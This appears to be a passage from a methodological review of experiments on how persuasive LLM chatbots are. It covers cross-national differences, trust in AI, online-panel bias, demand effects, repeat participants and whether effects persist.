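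If trust makes people easier to persuade, as Lin and colleagues' data suggest, a friendly persona might make a chatbot more persuasive to Brazilians and less persuasive to Japanese people. This is an inference, because the study did not involve any attempt to persuade people. Researchers could test it by having the plain or humanlike chatbot present a policy argument to the same six groups and measuring their opinions before and after.

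Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, suggest that results may also differ between countries because people's ideas about chatbots are likely to vary more across the world than within one culture. Someone who imagines that a chatbot draws on all available knowledge may defer to it, while someone who thinks its developers built in a political bias may resist before hearing an argument. The argument is based on communication theory and on transcripts from an earlier experiment with conspiracy believers, not on a comparison of countries.

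### When people think the chatbot is foreign

Many people use chatbots from another country, most often the United States or China. If they distrust that country, they might discount what the chatbot tells them. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this at the University of Oslo, but its participants were 403 American adults, recruited on Prolific in April 2026 with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity.

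Half the participants read about a new American model called DiscoveryAI, and half about a new Chinese one called ZhengheAI. Both were actually GPT-4o. The chatbot argued against each person's view for three rounds, about either whether national security requires some government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. On average, participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. There was no control group, so some of that change may have happened without the chatbot's arguments.

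The comparison between the two labels doesn't have this weakness, and Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in attitude change. Participants who read about the Chinese model expected it to be less honest and well-meaning, but just as competent. The analysis included only people who could recall the model's name and country afterwards, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

Liu and colleagues found a Bayes factor of 12 in favour of no difference and ruled out differences larger than 0.28 standard deviations. Their reported statistics imply that this limit is about 5 points, or half the average change, so a Chinese label could have reduced persuasion by a third without the study detecting it.

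The experiment also made the Chinese model easy to accept. Participants read a flattering description of an invented company, and the chatbot wrote fluent English about subjects with no direct link to China. A familiar brand, or an argument about Taiwan, might produce a different reaction. The paper's full title states that persuasive power "does not depend on their perceived national origin", although every participant was American. To find out whether people elsewhere react the same way, researchers would need to run the experiment in China, with the American model as the rival, and in countries such as Nigeria or Brazil, where both models would be foreign.

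### What changes when the model uses another language

Running an experiment in a new language can change how the model responds as well as who takes part. Developers train language models on far more English than Yoruba or Khmer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which leading models leaned towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and failed on scenarios about religion, food and names elsewhere. Newer models may do better, but researchers can't assume they work equally well in every language.

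If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts, this could affect the result in several ways. All of them are inferences from experiments in other languages:

- The model may offer fewer facts. At the British study's rate of about 0.3 points per claim, a model that made 25 claims in English but only 15 in Yoruba would lose about 3 points.
- The model may make more mistakes. This need not reduce persuasion by itself, since the number of claims mattered more than their accuracy in the British study. But people might notice errors about their own surroundings, as a farmer would if a chatbot gave the wrong price for fertilizer.
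- The model may sound awkward, or use words that nobody uses in conversation, and people may trust it less as a result.
- The facts may be newer to the listener. Where little has been written about a policy in someone's language, a chatbot's arguments are less likely to be familiar, which would make the effect larger.

The last of these works against the others, so it's unclear whether chatbots persuade less in languages they handle badly. The Polish experiment can't settle this because models have plenty of Polish text to learn from.

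Researchers have rarely varied the language on purpose. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), bilingual participants used an AI writing assistant to produce charity advertisements in English and Spanish, in random order. Other people then read advertisements and divided a sum of money between themselves and the wildlife charity WWF. Writers who started in Spanish relied on the assistant less when they switched to English, but this didn't change how persuasive the advertisements were overall. The experiment tested how people work with AI, not whether a chatbot persuades them better in one language. Spanish is also one of the most widely used languages online, so the results are of little help in predicting what would happen in a language used less online, such as Yoruba.

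Researchers could test this more directly by recruiting people who speak both English and Yoruba well and randomly assigning them to one of three conversations. One group would talk with the chatbot in English, another would talk with it in Yoruba, and the third would receive replies that the model wrote in English and then translated into Yoruba. The difference between the English group and the ordinary Yoruba group would measure the total effect of language for these people. If the translated conversations were more persuasive than the ordinary Yoruba ones, that would suggest the model can produce persuasive content in English that it fails to produce in Yoruba. Each group would need a control group surveyed in the same language, because people may answer survey questions differently in their two languages.

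Even this experiment provides little evidence about people who speak only Yoruba. Bilingual Nigerians are likely to have more schooling and more experience of English-language media, and either could affect how they respond.

Language also affects the tools researchers use to study conversations. Carrillo and colleagues translated their Italian conversations into English before using software to search them for faulty reasoning. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used Google Translate on participants' comments to analyse all the countries together. They also wrote the chatbot's instructions in English, whatever language it replied in. These choices are practical, but each makes it harder to notice what is particular to a language.

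### Online panels in lower-income countries

Moving an experiment to India or Nigeria doesn't remove the problem of relying on online volunteers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, which wasn't about persuasion, shows who such recruitment can reach. They used the crowd-working site Clickworker to recruit 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were willing to hand over their whole ChatGPT history for payment.

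| Country | Participants | Men | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 77% | 25 |
| Nigeria | 243 | 53% | 30 |
| Brazil | 246 | 45% | 32 |
| Pakistan | 206 | 76% | 24 |

Two-thirds of the whole sample were men. Many participants were students, and a smaller share had salaried office jobs than in the general adult population. The sample included no one who uses AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that their results describe active, digitally literate ChatGPT users on Clickworker, not the populations of the four countries. Some of this skew arises because the study required participants to have a ChatGPT account and share their messages, which a persuasion experiment wouldn't need. A persuasion experiment would still need people who can find paid work online, read the instructions and type replies.

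The samples also differ. An experiment that recruited this way would compare mostly young men in India with an older group in Brazil that was more than half women. If young men responded differently to a chatbot, the result could look like a difference between Indians and Brazilians.

If researchers reweighted the Indian sample to make it half women, its 127 women would have to represent all Indian women, including those who have never been online. Online panels probably leave out a larger share of the population in India and Pakistan than in Britain, because internet access is less widespread.

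The study can also help researchers choose topics for experiments. Health and wellness stood out in India and Brazil, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. Experiments on tax or immigration policy could miss the areas where chatbots have the most influence in these countries.

### Populations without evidence

Setting the studies side by side shows how little they overlap.

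| Study | Country and language | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Built to compare countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | China, in Chinese | 2,671 parents, through class teachers | Usual vaccine promotion | Vaccine bookings | No |
| Havin and Kleinman | Israel, in Hebrew | 200 people from public online groups | Human partners and written text | Changed yes-or-no answers | No |
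| Carrillo and colleagues | Italy, in Italian | 770 members of one panel | Four AI models | Self-reported opinion change | No |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | India, Britain and the United States | 10,101 crowd workers | One-sided cards | Beliefs, petitions and payments | Yes |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Ten countries, in local languages | 3,500 panel members | A plainer chatbot | Trust and engagement | Yes |
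| Liu and colleagues | United States, in English | 403 people on Prolific | The same chatbot with another label | Attitude change | No |

None of these experiments combines a persuasive political conversation, a control group without persuasion and participants from outside the usual four countries. Experiments with all three features seem to be missing, or at least very rare, in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, France, Germany and the Netherlands. The evidence from Brazil, Japan and Nigeria covers how people see a chatbot, but not whether it changes their opinions. Even that evidence leaves out people who speak only Hausa or Tamil, because the Nigerian participants used English and the Indian participants used Hindi.

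Other gaps are not specific to one country. People who can't read can't use a text chatbot, so studying them would require voice conversations. All the experiments in the table tested adults, although teenagers also use chatbots. The studies also don't cover political persuasion in places where criticizing the government is dangerous. The Chinese trial concerned a vaccine that health officials already recommended, and people might respond very differently to a chatbot that argued against official policy. They might also hide a change of mind from researchers, so an ordinary survey could find no effect even if the chatbot had persuaded them.

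## Whether heavy AI use makes panel workers easier or harder to persuade

Under the general formula for panel error, the distortion from AI use in a persuasion experiment equals the gap in use between panel members and the public, multiplied by the change in persuasive effect associated with heavier use. Two of the election experiments provide estimates of that change, but the gap is harder to estimate.

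### How much the public and panel members use AI

Surveys that Carrillo and colleagues cite found that about a third of American adults, and more than half of those under 30, had used ChatGPT. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites later data from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its survey panel from random addresses. About half of American adults used AI chatbots in 2026, and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, used them to search for information. Part of the increase may come from the wording, since the earlier figure covers only ChatGPT and the later one covers AI chatbots in general.

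Prolific members probably use AI more than the general public does. They find paid work online, are comfortable typing to strangers and tend to be younger, and some let AI write their survey answers. But this evidence is indirect, and persuasion researchers' questions about AI use differ from Pew's, so their results can't be compared directly with Pew's figures.

In Canada and Poland, for example, Lin and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, with the statement "I use large language models like ChatGPT regularly in my everyday life/work." Pew would count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month as a user, but that person might answer 10 here. Carrillo and colleagues asked Italians only whether they were already familiar with models like ChatGPT, so someone who had tried one once could give the same answer as someone who used one all day. Lin and colleagues'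 summary of their samples reports average trust in AI, political interest, conservatism and belief in God, but not average AI use.

Researchers could measure the gap directly and cheaply by putting Pew's question, word for word, to 1,000 Prolific members in the same month as Pew's survey. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. The advertisement for the study shouldn't mention AI, because that might attract AI users. They could then ask the same question in a study that does advertise a conversation with a chatbot. Comparing the two results would show how much of the gap comes from who joins Prolific and how much from who chooses studies about AI.

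### Why heavy users might be easier to persuade

People who use chatbots every day may come to trust them. Someone who has received many useful answers about spreadsheets and train times may be quicker to accept a chatbot's claims about immigration and less inclined to check them. Carrillo and colleagues cite experiments in which participants consulted an AI often and followed its advice even when that advice was wrong.

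Experienced users may also get more out of a conversation because they know to ask for figures and examples and to push back on vague answers. If this draws out more factual claims, it could make the conversation more persuasive, even if these users trust the chatbot no more than other people do.

A single conversation doesn't seem to build much trust in AI. According to the supplement to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, average trust among the American participants was about 54 out of 100 before the conversation and 53 afterwards. In Poland, trust was one to three points lower after the standard conversations. If use increases trust, it probably does so over many conversations, or mainly when the chatbot is helping with a task the person wants done.

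### Why they might be harder to persuade

Regular users also have more chances to see chatbots make mistakes. McQue reports that chatbots have given wrong answers about voting, and someone who has caught an error like this may check the next claim more carefully. Jillian Fisher suggested this explanation for why people who know more about AI may be less susceptible to it.

Users may also learn to discount flattery. Chatbots often praise a question or agree with the person before answering. The election chatbots had instructions to begin by gently acknowledging the participant's views. Daily users might be more likely than newcomers to recognize this as routine chatbot behavior rather than a sign of an open mind.

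Heavy users may also have heard the arguments already. If they ask chatbots about politics at home, some of the persuasion may have happened before the experiment began, leaving less to measure. This form of pretreatment would make heavy users look resistant even if chatbots had influenced them more than anyone else.

These processes could operate in the same person and partly cancel out. The overall relationship between AI use and persuasion might then be weak even if trust and knowledge of AI's faults both had large effects. To separate these effects, researchers would need to ask people how often they use AI, how much they trust it and what they know about its mistakes.

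### The tests in Canada and Poland

As referees, Vargiu and Nai called people's chatbot habits "a possibly very important confounder". Random assignment prevents these habits from confounding the average effect, but the effect can still vary with them. Lin and colleagues tested for this among people whose chatbots had the standard instructions.

In Canada, the estimated persuasive effect was 2.37 points larger with heavier AI use (95% interval −0.29 to 5.04). In Poland, the estimated difference was 0.80 points (−2.62 to 4.23). The replies to referees in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* don't specify how large a difference in AI use these figures correspond to.

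These figures are probably changes in the effect for a one-SD difference in AI use. They can't be changes per point on the 0–100 scale, since 2.37 points for each point of AI use would add up to 237 points between the bottom and the top. In the supplement's regression tables, Lin and colleagues convert people's opening answers on each main outcome into standard deviations, and they may have done the same with AI use.

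The margins of error support this reading. When about half the participants get each chatbot, a standard result gives approximately:

$$\text{standard error of the moderation estimate} \approx \frac{\text{standard error of the average effect}}{\text{SD of the moderator, as entered in the regression}}$$

The moderation estimates are almost certainly changes per SD of AI use. In Canada, the average effect has a standard error of 1.29, and the moderation estimate has a standard error of 1.36, inferred from the width of its interval. In Poland, the figures are 1.66 and 1.75. Both pairs imply that the moderator has an SD of about 0.95, close to the 1 that standardizing would produce. If Lin and colleagues had split people into heavy and light users at the median, the SD would have been 0.5 and the moderation estimates' standard errors about twice as large.

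### How large the bias could be

Suppose panel members score one SD higher on AI use than the public. For a yes-or-no measure, that would be a large but not absurd gap, roughly the difference between a panel in which 85% use chatbots and a public in which 50% do.

The table shows what the effect on the public would then be, assuming that AI use is the only relevant difference. Each effect is again the gap between people who talked with opposing chatbots. The last column pools the two countries, giving more weight to the more precise estimate.

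| | Canada | Poland | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the sample | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Change in effect per SD of AI use | 2.4 (−0.3 to 5.0) | 0.8 (−2.6 to 4.2) | 1.8 (−0.3 to 3.9) |
| Effect in a public one SD lower | 7.7 (5.0 to 10.3) | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.6) | 8.2 (6.1 to 10.3) |

The pooled estimate implies that the panel result would be 1.8 points too high, about a fifth above the true effect of 8.2 points. If the gap in AI use were half a standard deviation, the error would be 0.9 points.

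The Canadian interval is wide enough that the panel result could be twice the true effect or slightly below it. In Poland, the panel could be overstating the effect by about four points or understating it by more than two. The ranges in the bottom row also treat the effect measured in the sample as exact. Allowing for error in that effect widens the pooled range to about 5 to 11.

Even so, AI use is very unlikely to account for the whole effect. If the effect changes by 1.8 points per SD of AI use, panel members would have to average more than five SDs above the public in AI use for the effect on the public to be zero. At the highest plausible figure, 3.9 points, they would still have to average about two and a half SDs above the public.

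These calculations assume that how easily people are persuaded changes linearly with AI use, but it might not. Occasional users might be easier to persuade than both complete beginners and daily users, for example, because they have seen chatbots do impressive things but haven't yet caught them in many mistakes. A linear model could miss that pattern entirely.

### "Not a key moderator"

Lin and colleagues concluded that people's AI habits were "not a key moderator" of persuasion, and Vargiu and Nai found the analysis convincing. The conclusion is reasonable if it means that chatbots can also persuade people who don't use AI heavily, but too strong if it means that AI use makes little difference to the size of the effect.

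Neither estimate was statistically significant, but that shows only that the data are compatible with no change. The Canadian data fit a change of 5 points per SD as well as they fit no change. The Canadian experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the true change was at least about 3.8 points per SD, more than a third of the average effect. It could easily have missed a moderator strong enough to matter for predicting the effect on the general public.

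The Polish and Canadian estimates differ by 1.6 points, with a margin of error of more than 4, so the true figure could be the same in both countries. The pooled estimate points towards larger effects on heavy users but is still not statistically significant.

The results for stated votes are similarly inconclusive. In Canada, the effect on voting for Carney's party grew by 3.15 pp per SD of AI use (−0.16 to 6.45), compared with an average effect of 8.4 pp. The effect for Poilievre's party grew by 1.02 pp (−2.34 to 4.37). In Poland, the changes were 0.50 pp for Trzaskowski and −0.01 pp for Nawrocki, each with a margin of error of more than 4 pp. The votes came from the same people as the preference ratings, so these four results are not separate pieces of evidence.

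Researchers would need about 3,500 people to talk with one of the two opposing chatbots to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1.8 points per standard deviation. The Canadian test had 766 and the Polish test had 523. Lin and colleagues could have more accurately described AI use as a possible moderator of uncertain strength.

### Trust in AI

The evidence for trust is stronger. Lin and colleagues gave their causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for moderators, 19 traits of the Canadian participants, including trust in AI and everyday AI use. Trust had the highest importance score, which is based on how often and how early the forest used a trait to divide people into groups with different effects. The researchers then estimated effects on people they had held back from the search, which reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern. In Poland, the most important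 trait was age, and effects were smaller on older people.

AI use may still matter. If people who use AI a lot also trust it, the forest can split them by trust and gain little from splitting them again by use. Something similar may apply to age, since young people use AI more. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't add separate bias estimates for trust and use, because if the two traits overlap, the sum would count part of the same error twice.

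Carrillo and colleagues also found that people with more trust in language models reported larger changes of opinion. They measured trust with an eight-question scale before every conversation, so the conversation couldn't have influenced the answers. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of effortful thinking also reported more change. The result for effortful thinking fits the idea that chatbots persuade by giving people something to think about. But participants judged for themselves whether their opinions had changed, so agreeable people may just have been more willing to say yes.

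#### Trust doesn't explain the gap between countries

Even if trust makes individuals easier to persuade, the chatbots' effects in the election experiments did not consistently increase with a country's average trust in AI. Canadian participants trusted AI least, averaging 42.4 out of 100, but the chatbots moved them much more than they moved the Americans in the presidential experiment, who averaged 53.8. Polish participants trusted AI most, at 58.3, and moved about as far as the Canadians.

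The Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics does not fit well either. Participants rated their trust at 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 52 out of 100, which is close to the figure in the presidential experiment. But the chatbots shifted their views several times as much.

The Canadian figure for trust before the conversation may be wrong. Lin and colleagues report an average of 42 with an SD of 16.7, compared with SDs of about 28 in the other two countries. In the supplement, a difference of one SD in trust before the conversation goes with a difference of 23.3 points afterwards. If the SD were 16.7, the conversation would have had to push trusting and distrustful people much further apart. In the same regression, average trust after the conversation is about 49. Since trust hardly changed in the United States and fell slightly in Poland, the true Canadian starting average may have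 been closer to 49 than to 42. But 49 would still be the lowest of the three countries, so the conclusion would not change.

The individual and national results are compatible. Trust can explain why some Canadians moved more than others, while the candidates, the topics or the chatbots' instructions explain why Canadians moved more than Americans. If anything, the trust figures make the national gap slightly harder to explain, because on trust alone the effect should have been smaller in Canada.

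#### Whether trust or use causes the difference

To correct a panel result, researchers only need to know how strongly trust in AI predicts the effect and how panel members' trust compares with the public's. They don't need to know whether trust causes people to be persuaded. Reweighting by trust would still help if, for example, trust partly reflected a general readiness to listen.

The cause matters for predicting future effects. If using AI makes people easier to persuade, effects should grow as more people use chatbots every day. If early adopters were already easier to persuade, the spread of AI would bring the public's level of use closer to the panel's without making anyone else easier to persuade. A gap between the panel and the public measured in 2025 could therefore be out of date within a year or two.

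An experiment could test whether using AI changes how easily people are persuaded by giving a random half of a group of non-users a free chatbot subscription and some help getting started. Three months later, everyone would have the same persuasive conversation. If the new users changed their views more than the others did, AI use would be part of what makes people easier to persuade.

### The people who refuse to use AI

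Every sample in this research leaves out people who refuse to talk with an AI. Researchers generally tell participants that they will or might talk with one, as informed consent requires, and those who object can choose another study or close the page. Researchers can't easily avoid losing these people, because the conversation with the AI is the treatment being tested.

Refusing to use AI is different from never having used it. A retired bus driver who has never opened ChatGPT may be happy to try it for a small fee, and could appear in a panel study with a very low AI-use score. An illustrator who thinks AI companies stole her work may know a lot about chatbots and still decline the same offer. The half of American adults who don't use chatbots must include both kinds of people, and Pew's headline figure doesn't separate them.

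Weighting can make light AI users count for more, but it can't add people who refuse to talk with an AI. Even the lowest scorers on Lin and colleagues' question had agreed to talk with one. Extrapolating from heavy and light users to people who refuse would be guesswork, because there is no data on that group. Some might argue with every claim, while others might be easy to persuade once they started talking.

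How much this matters depends on what researchers want to predict. If a campaign puts a chatbot on its website, people who refuse will never talk with it, and the average effect of offering a conversation is roughly:

$$\text{effect of the offer} = \text{share who accept} \times \text{effect on those who accept}$$

If 60% of people accept an offer to talk with an AI and move by 8 points, the offer moves the whole group by 4.8 points on average, regardless of how the others would have responded. But people who refuse may still encounter AI without choosing to, such as when a chatbot answers their call to the bank or writes the text messages that a campaign sends under a volunteer's name. Predicting how much those encounters would persuade them requires data on people who would turn down a conversation with an AI.

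### A sample that would settle the matter

The best design would recruit a probability sample for a survey on current affairs, without mentioning AI in the invitation. Everyone would first answer Pew's question about chatbot use and questions on how often they use AI, how much they trust it, what they know about its mistakes and what they think about several political issues. The researchers would then offer a random group the chance to talk with a chatbot, making clear that it was an AI. People who declined would still answer the final questions, so they would stay in the data.

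Researchers could also randomly offer some people $2 for the conversation and others $20. More people should accept the higher offer. Comparing the two groups would give an estimate of the effect on people who would talk with an AI only for the higher payment. These people are probably more like refusers than anyone in the existing studies.

Another random group would read a short text containing the chatbot's main arguments and would not be told who or what wrote it until the end of the study. Almost everyone can read a text, including people who would never open a chatbot. If refusers responded to it as much as other people did, that would suggest they resist the technology and not the arguments. A control group would answer the same questions without any persuasion.

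The researchers would also run the same study on Prolific in the same weeks. They could then compare AI use in the two samples, estimate how the effect changes with use in each, and check whether reweighting the Prolific sample reproduced the random sample's result. If it didn't, AI use could not fully explain the difference. About 3,500 conversations in the random sample would be enough to detect a 1.8-point change in the effect per SD of AI use, if participants were split evenly between two opposing chatbots and their opinions varied about as much as the Canadians' did.

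## Survey experience and the quality of panel answers

Panel members also tend to have more practice at answering surveys than other people. Many have taken part in a lot of experiments, some rush their answers, and some let AI write them. These habits can make chatbots look more or less persuasive than they are.

### Familiarity with the task

In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Jesse Chandler and colleagues (2015) had people complete the same 12 experimental tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially when a person moved to a different experimental group.

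A likely reason is that people remember their earlier answers. If someone guesses a city's population after seeing a high number, and guesses again a week later after seeing a low one, the second guess will partly repeat the first. The guesses of the high-number and low-number groups therefore end up closer together.

AI persuasion experiments are less exposed to this problem because researchers ask for people's opinions just before the conversation, so the first rating already reflects any lasting effect of an earlier study. People also rarely discuss the same issue twice when there are hundreds of issues, as in most of the British study. But pretreatment could still make the effect smaller among people who saw the same arguments in an earlier study.

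The experiments with expert persuaders offer a hint of this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. However, they measured knowledge of the issue rather than experience with surveys, and these figures are for the AI's lead over humans rather than its whole effect.

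Later research on professional respondents is fairly reassuring about the quality of their answers. In *Survey Professionalism* (2025), Bernhard Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues used web-browsing records to measure how much time 3,886 Americans spent on survey sites. By their strictest measure, 34.7% of those recruited through Lucid were survey professionals, compared with 7.6% from YouGov and 1.7% from Facebook. The professionals were somewhat more likely to rush and to try to take the same survey twice, but they didn't answer more randomly or differ systematically in their politics. These findings don't show how professionals would respond to a chatbot.

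### People who took part more than once

In February 2026, *Science* published a correction to the British study to distinguish the number of responses from the number of participants. About 45% of the study's 76,977 responses came from people who had already taken part in it.

Repeat participation can make results look more precise than they are, because two answers from one person provide less information than answers from two people. For a comparison between groups, the variance of the estimate grows by roughly:

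$$1 + (m - 1) \times r_{\text{assignment}} \times r_{\text{opinion}}$$

Here *m* is the number of responses per person, about 1.8 in the British study. The first *r* is how similar a person's group assignments are from one occasion to the next, and the second is how similar the unexplained parts of their answers are. The software assigned people to groups afresh in each experiment, so the first *r* is close to zero and the margins of error need little adjustment. If people had stayed in the same group each time and the second *r* were 0.3, the margins should have been about 11% wider.

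The correction matters more for generalizing, because the study had far fewer participants than its headline number, and many of them had already talked with a persuasive chatbot. If that experience made people resistant, effects should have fallen as the project went on. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points in the first experiment and, as Hackenburg and colleagues report, by 8.6 points in the third. These results show no sign of a large decline, although the issues also changed between the two experiments.

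Participants repeated the task more often in the expert study. In its three experiments on political attitudes, 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations, an average of about four each. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so four add up to nearly an hour of debate per person. The AI also outperformed human persuaders in people's first sessions, so its lead did not depend on participants having had practice.

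Testing whether practice changes the persuasive effect requires a regression term that multiplies the treatment by the number of earlier conversations. The main model in the expert study includes the number of earlier conversations, which allows for a general drift in people's answers, but it leaves out that term. The team has posted its data, so other researchers may be able to add the term without running a new experiment.

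Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less persuasive over the course of a ten-question quiz, while human persuaders did not. They recruited 1,242 people on Prolific, some to take the quiz and others to act as persuaders. Most quiz takers chatted with either a human persuader or Claude. Both kinds of persuader pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

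The researchers attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. About half of its advice was deliberately misleading, so this is evidence that people learn to distrust a bad adviser, not that they tire of chatbots in general. Researchers usually explain the purpose of a persuasion study at the end, so panel members who have repeatedly learned that a chatbot had a hidden aim may also be warier next time. If so, panels would understate the effect on newcomers.

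### Telling researchers what they want to hear

A demand effect would usually push the result in the opposite direction, because participants who want to be helpful would overstate how much the chatbot had changed their views.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested whether participants change their answers to match what they think the researchers expect. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random part of each sample what the researchers expected to find. Telling them didn't change the treatment effects. Even offering participants money to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce a demand effect.

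That is good evidence that survey takers don't automatically give researchers the answers they want, but it may not cover chatbots that argue openly for one side. After ten minutes with such a chatbot, participants know which way it was meant to move them. They may also feel some social pressure to concede a point to a polite partner. But they have also just given their original opinion, and some will want to appear consistent, which would make the effect look smaller.

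Other experiments have varied how much people knew about the persuader's aims. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had chatbots promote sponsored products to shoppers. When the researchers labelled those products and warned people that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% still chose one, only slightly fewer than without the warning. If people had mainly been trying to help the researchers, telling them the aim clearly should have raised that figure.

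When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share fell to 40.7%. This could be a demand effect, if people complied less because they didn't know what the chatbot was trying to get them to do. The drop could be explained equally well by the chatbot having to sell less forcefully to hide its aim.

People can be harder to persuade when they suspect a chatbot of bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy. Showing them a short message beforehand calling the model biased against their side made it less persuasive.

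#### A limit on the size of demand effects

Comparing human and AI persuaders gives a rough limit on the size of any demand effect. In the expert study, participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, and both kinds of partner argued openly for the same position. Ordinary Prolific users moved opinions by 4.7 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them by 8.2 points more than that. If demand had the same effect in both cases, it could account for at most about 4.7 of the AI's roughly 13 points.

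The election experiments also suggest that participants weren't simply trying to please the researchers. Chatbots told to avoid facts were much less persuasive, even though they were still plainly trying to win people over. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers should have changed their answers with or without the facts.

Both comparisons assume that demand is equally strong whoever is arguing. They would understate demand if people felt more obliged to concede to a partner who made a better case. A more direct test would be to tell half the participants that the researchers expect the chatbot to change their minds, and the other half that the researchers expect it to fail. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after accounting for starting opinions, about 900 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

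In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot secretly argued for or against universal basic income, and its effect was very small. Because the persuasion was secret, demand could have had only a small influence on answers, so demand might explain much of the effect of open persuasion. The difference might also come from how the chatbot delivered its arguments, since it had to wait for a suitable moment to bring up the policy. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

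### What money and time can rule out

Demand effects should matter less when participants lose money by going along with the chatbot. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers, so following bad advice out of politeness reduced their earnings. People still followed Claude towards the wrong answer 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders, and its misleading advice made them less accurate than people who took the quiz alone. Participants may have trusted Claude too much, but they had little reason to pretend to agree with it.

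Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether talking with an AI increases charitable giving. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average than those who had a neutral conversation, while professional canvassers raised donations by less than 7 pence. Each person could take part in this experiment only once, so practice with the same task can't explain the result.

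Real donations are better evidence than a slider rating, but people may give because they think the researchers are watching, and a bonus is easier to give away than money they already had. In the shopping study, researchers could also compare the value people placed on a product with a cash payout. People in the persuasion groups valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen freely did.

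Asking again later is another check, since the wish to please should fade once the conversation is over. But real persuasion fades too. If *d* is the share of the immediate effect that comes from demand, and *k* is the share of real persuasion that lasts, then:

$$\text{share remaining} = (1 - d) \times k$$

A month after the British conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. At least that much of the original effect was real persuasion, unless the persuasion grew over time or people were still trying to please the researchers. All of the original effect could have been real persuasion if most of what people learned had faded within the month.

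Waiting longer lowers that minimum. In the expert study, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, so the follow-up shows only that this much was real. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting this long are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please. This is reasonable for the part that lasted, but either could still explain the part that disappeared. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision made about four and a half months later.

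A much smaller experiment found no fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people talked with both a neutral chatbot and one designed to change their moral judgments. The difference between the two on the researchers' index of persuasion was 0.107 immediately afterward and 0.128 two weeks later. The later result barely reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers, so it adds little to the British follow-up.

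#### A problem with the American follow-up

Persistence in the American election experiment is another possible check, but a limited one, because the method used to measure it can show persistence even when nobody has been persuaded. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that 34% of the immediate change in candidate preference remained more than a month later, along with 50% of the change in stated votes for Harris and 63% of the change for Trump.

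Suppose people's opinions never change, but each rating includes a little random error. The method uses the first two ratings to predict the third. Both are imperfect readings of the same opinion, so the second one helps with the prediction even though the conversation did nothing. The estimated persistence would be:

$$p = \frac{V}{2V + E}$$

Here *V* is how much true opinions vary between people, and *E* is the variance of the random errors. If the errors are small, *p* is just under 50%. Lin and colleagues supported their method with simulations, but they assumed that every change between the first two ratings came from the conversation.

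The American effect may have lasted, but 34% is weak evidence that it did. The British follow-up is a better guide because it compared randomly assigned groups.

### Careless answers

People who click through a survey without reading it usually make the measured effect smaller. If 10% of participants ignore the conversation and everyone else moves by 10 points, the average shift is 9 points.

Researchers can more safely remove careless participants before the conversation than during it. The British study used a writing test before the conversation, so it removed the same sort of people from every group. Excluding people for typing short replies during the conversation could make the remaining groups no longer comparable, because people who write little to a persuasive chatbot may differ from those who write little in a neutral chat.

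People who leave partway through cause a similar problem. In the expert study, 3.5% to 5.0% of participants dropped out after being matched with a partner. In two of the four experiments, fewer people left the AI and neutral conversations than the conversations with human persuaders. To test how much this could have distorted the results, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reran the comparison after removing people from the group with fewer dropouts, once taking out the most persuaded and once the least persuaded. The AI was still more persuasive than the humans in both cases.

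The robustness checks in the supplement to the election paper include analyses without low-quality data. How much such exclusions could matter depends on how many people answered carelessly, and the published results put a rough limit on that number. If a share *c* of participants gave random answers both times, while everyone else gave perfectly consistent ones, the first rating would explain this share of the variation in the second:

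$$R^2 \approx (1 - c)^2$$

The American figure of 94% corresponds to about 3% random answers, and the Canadian and Polish figure of 79% to about 11%. These limits would be higher if random answers were less spread out than real ones. But people also change their answers because they are persuaded or unsure, so the true shares of random answers could be much lower.

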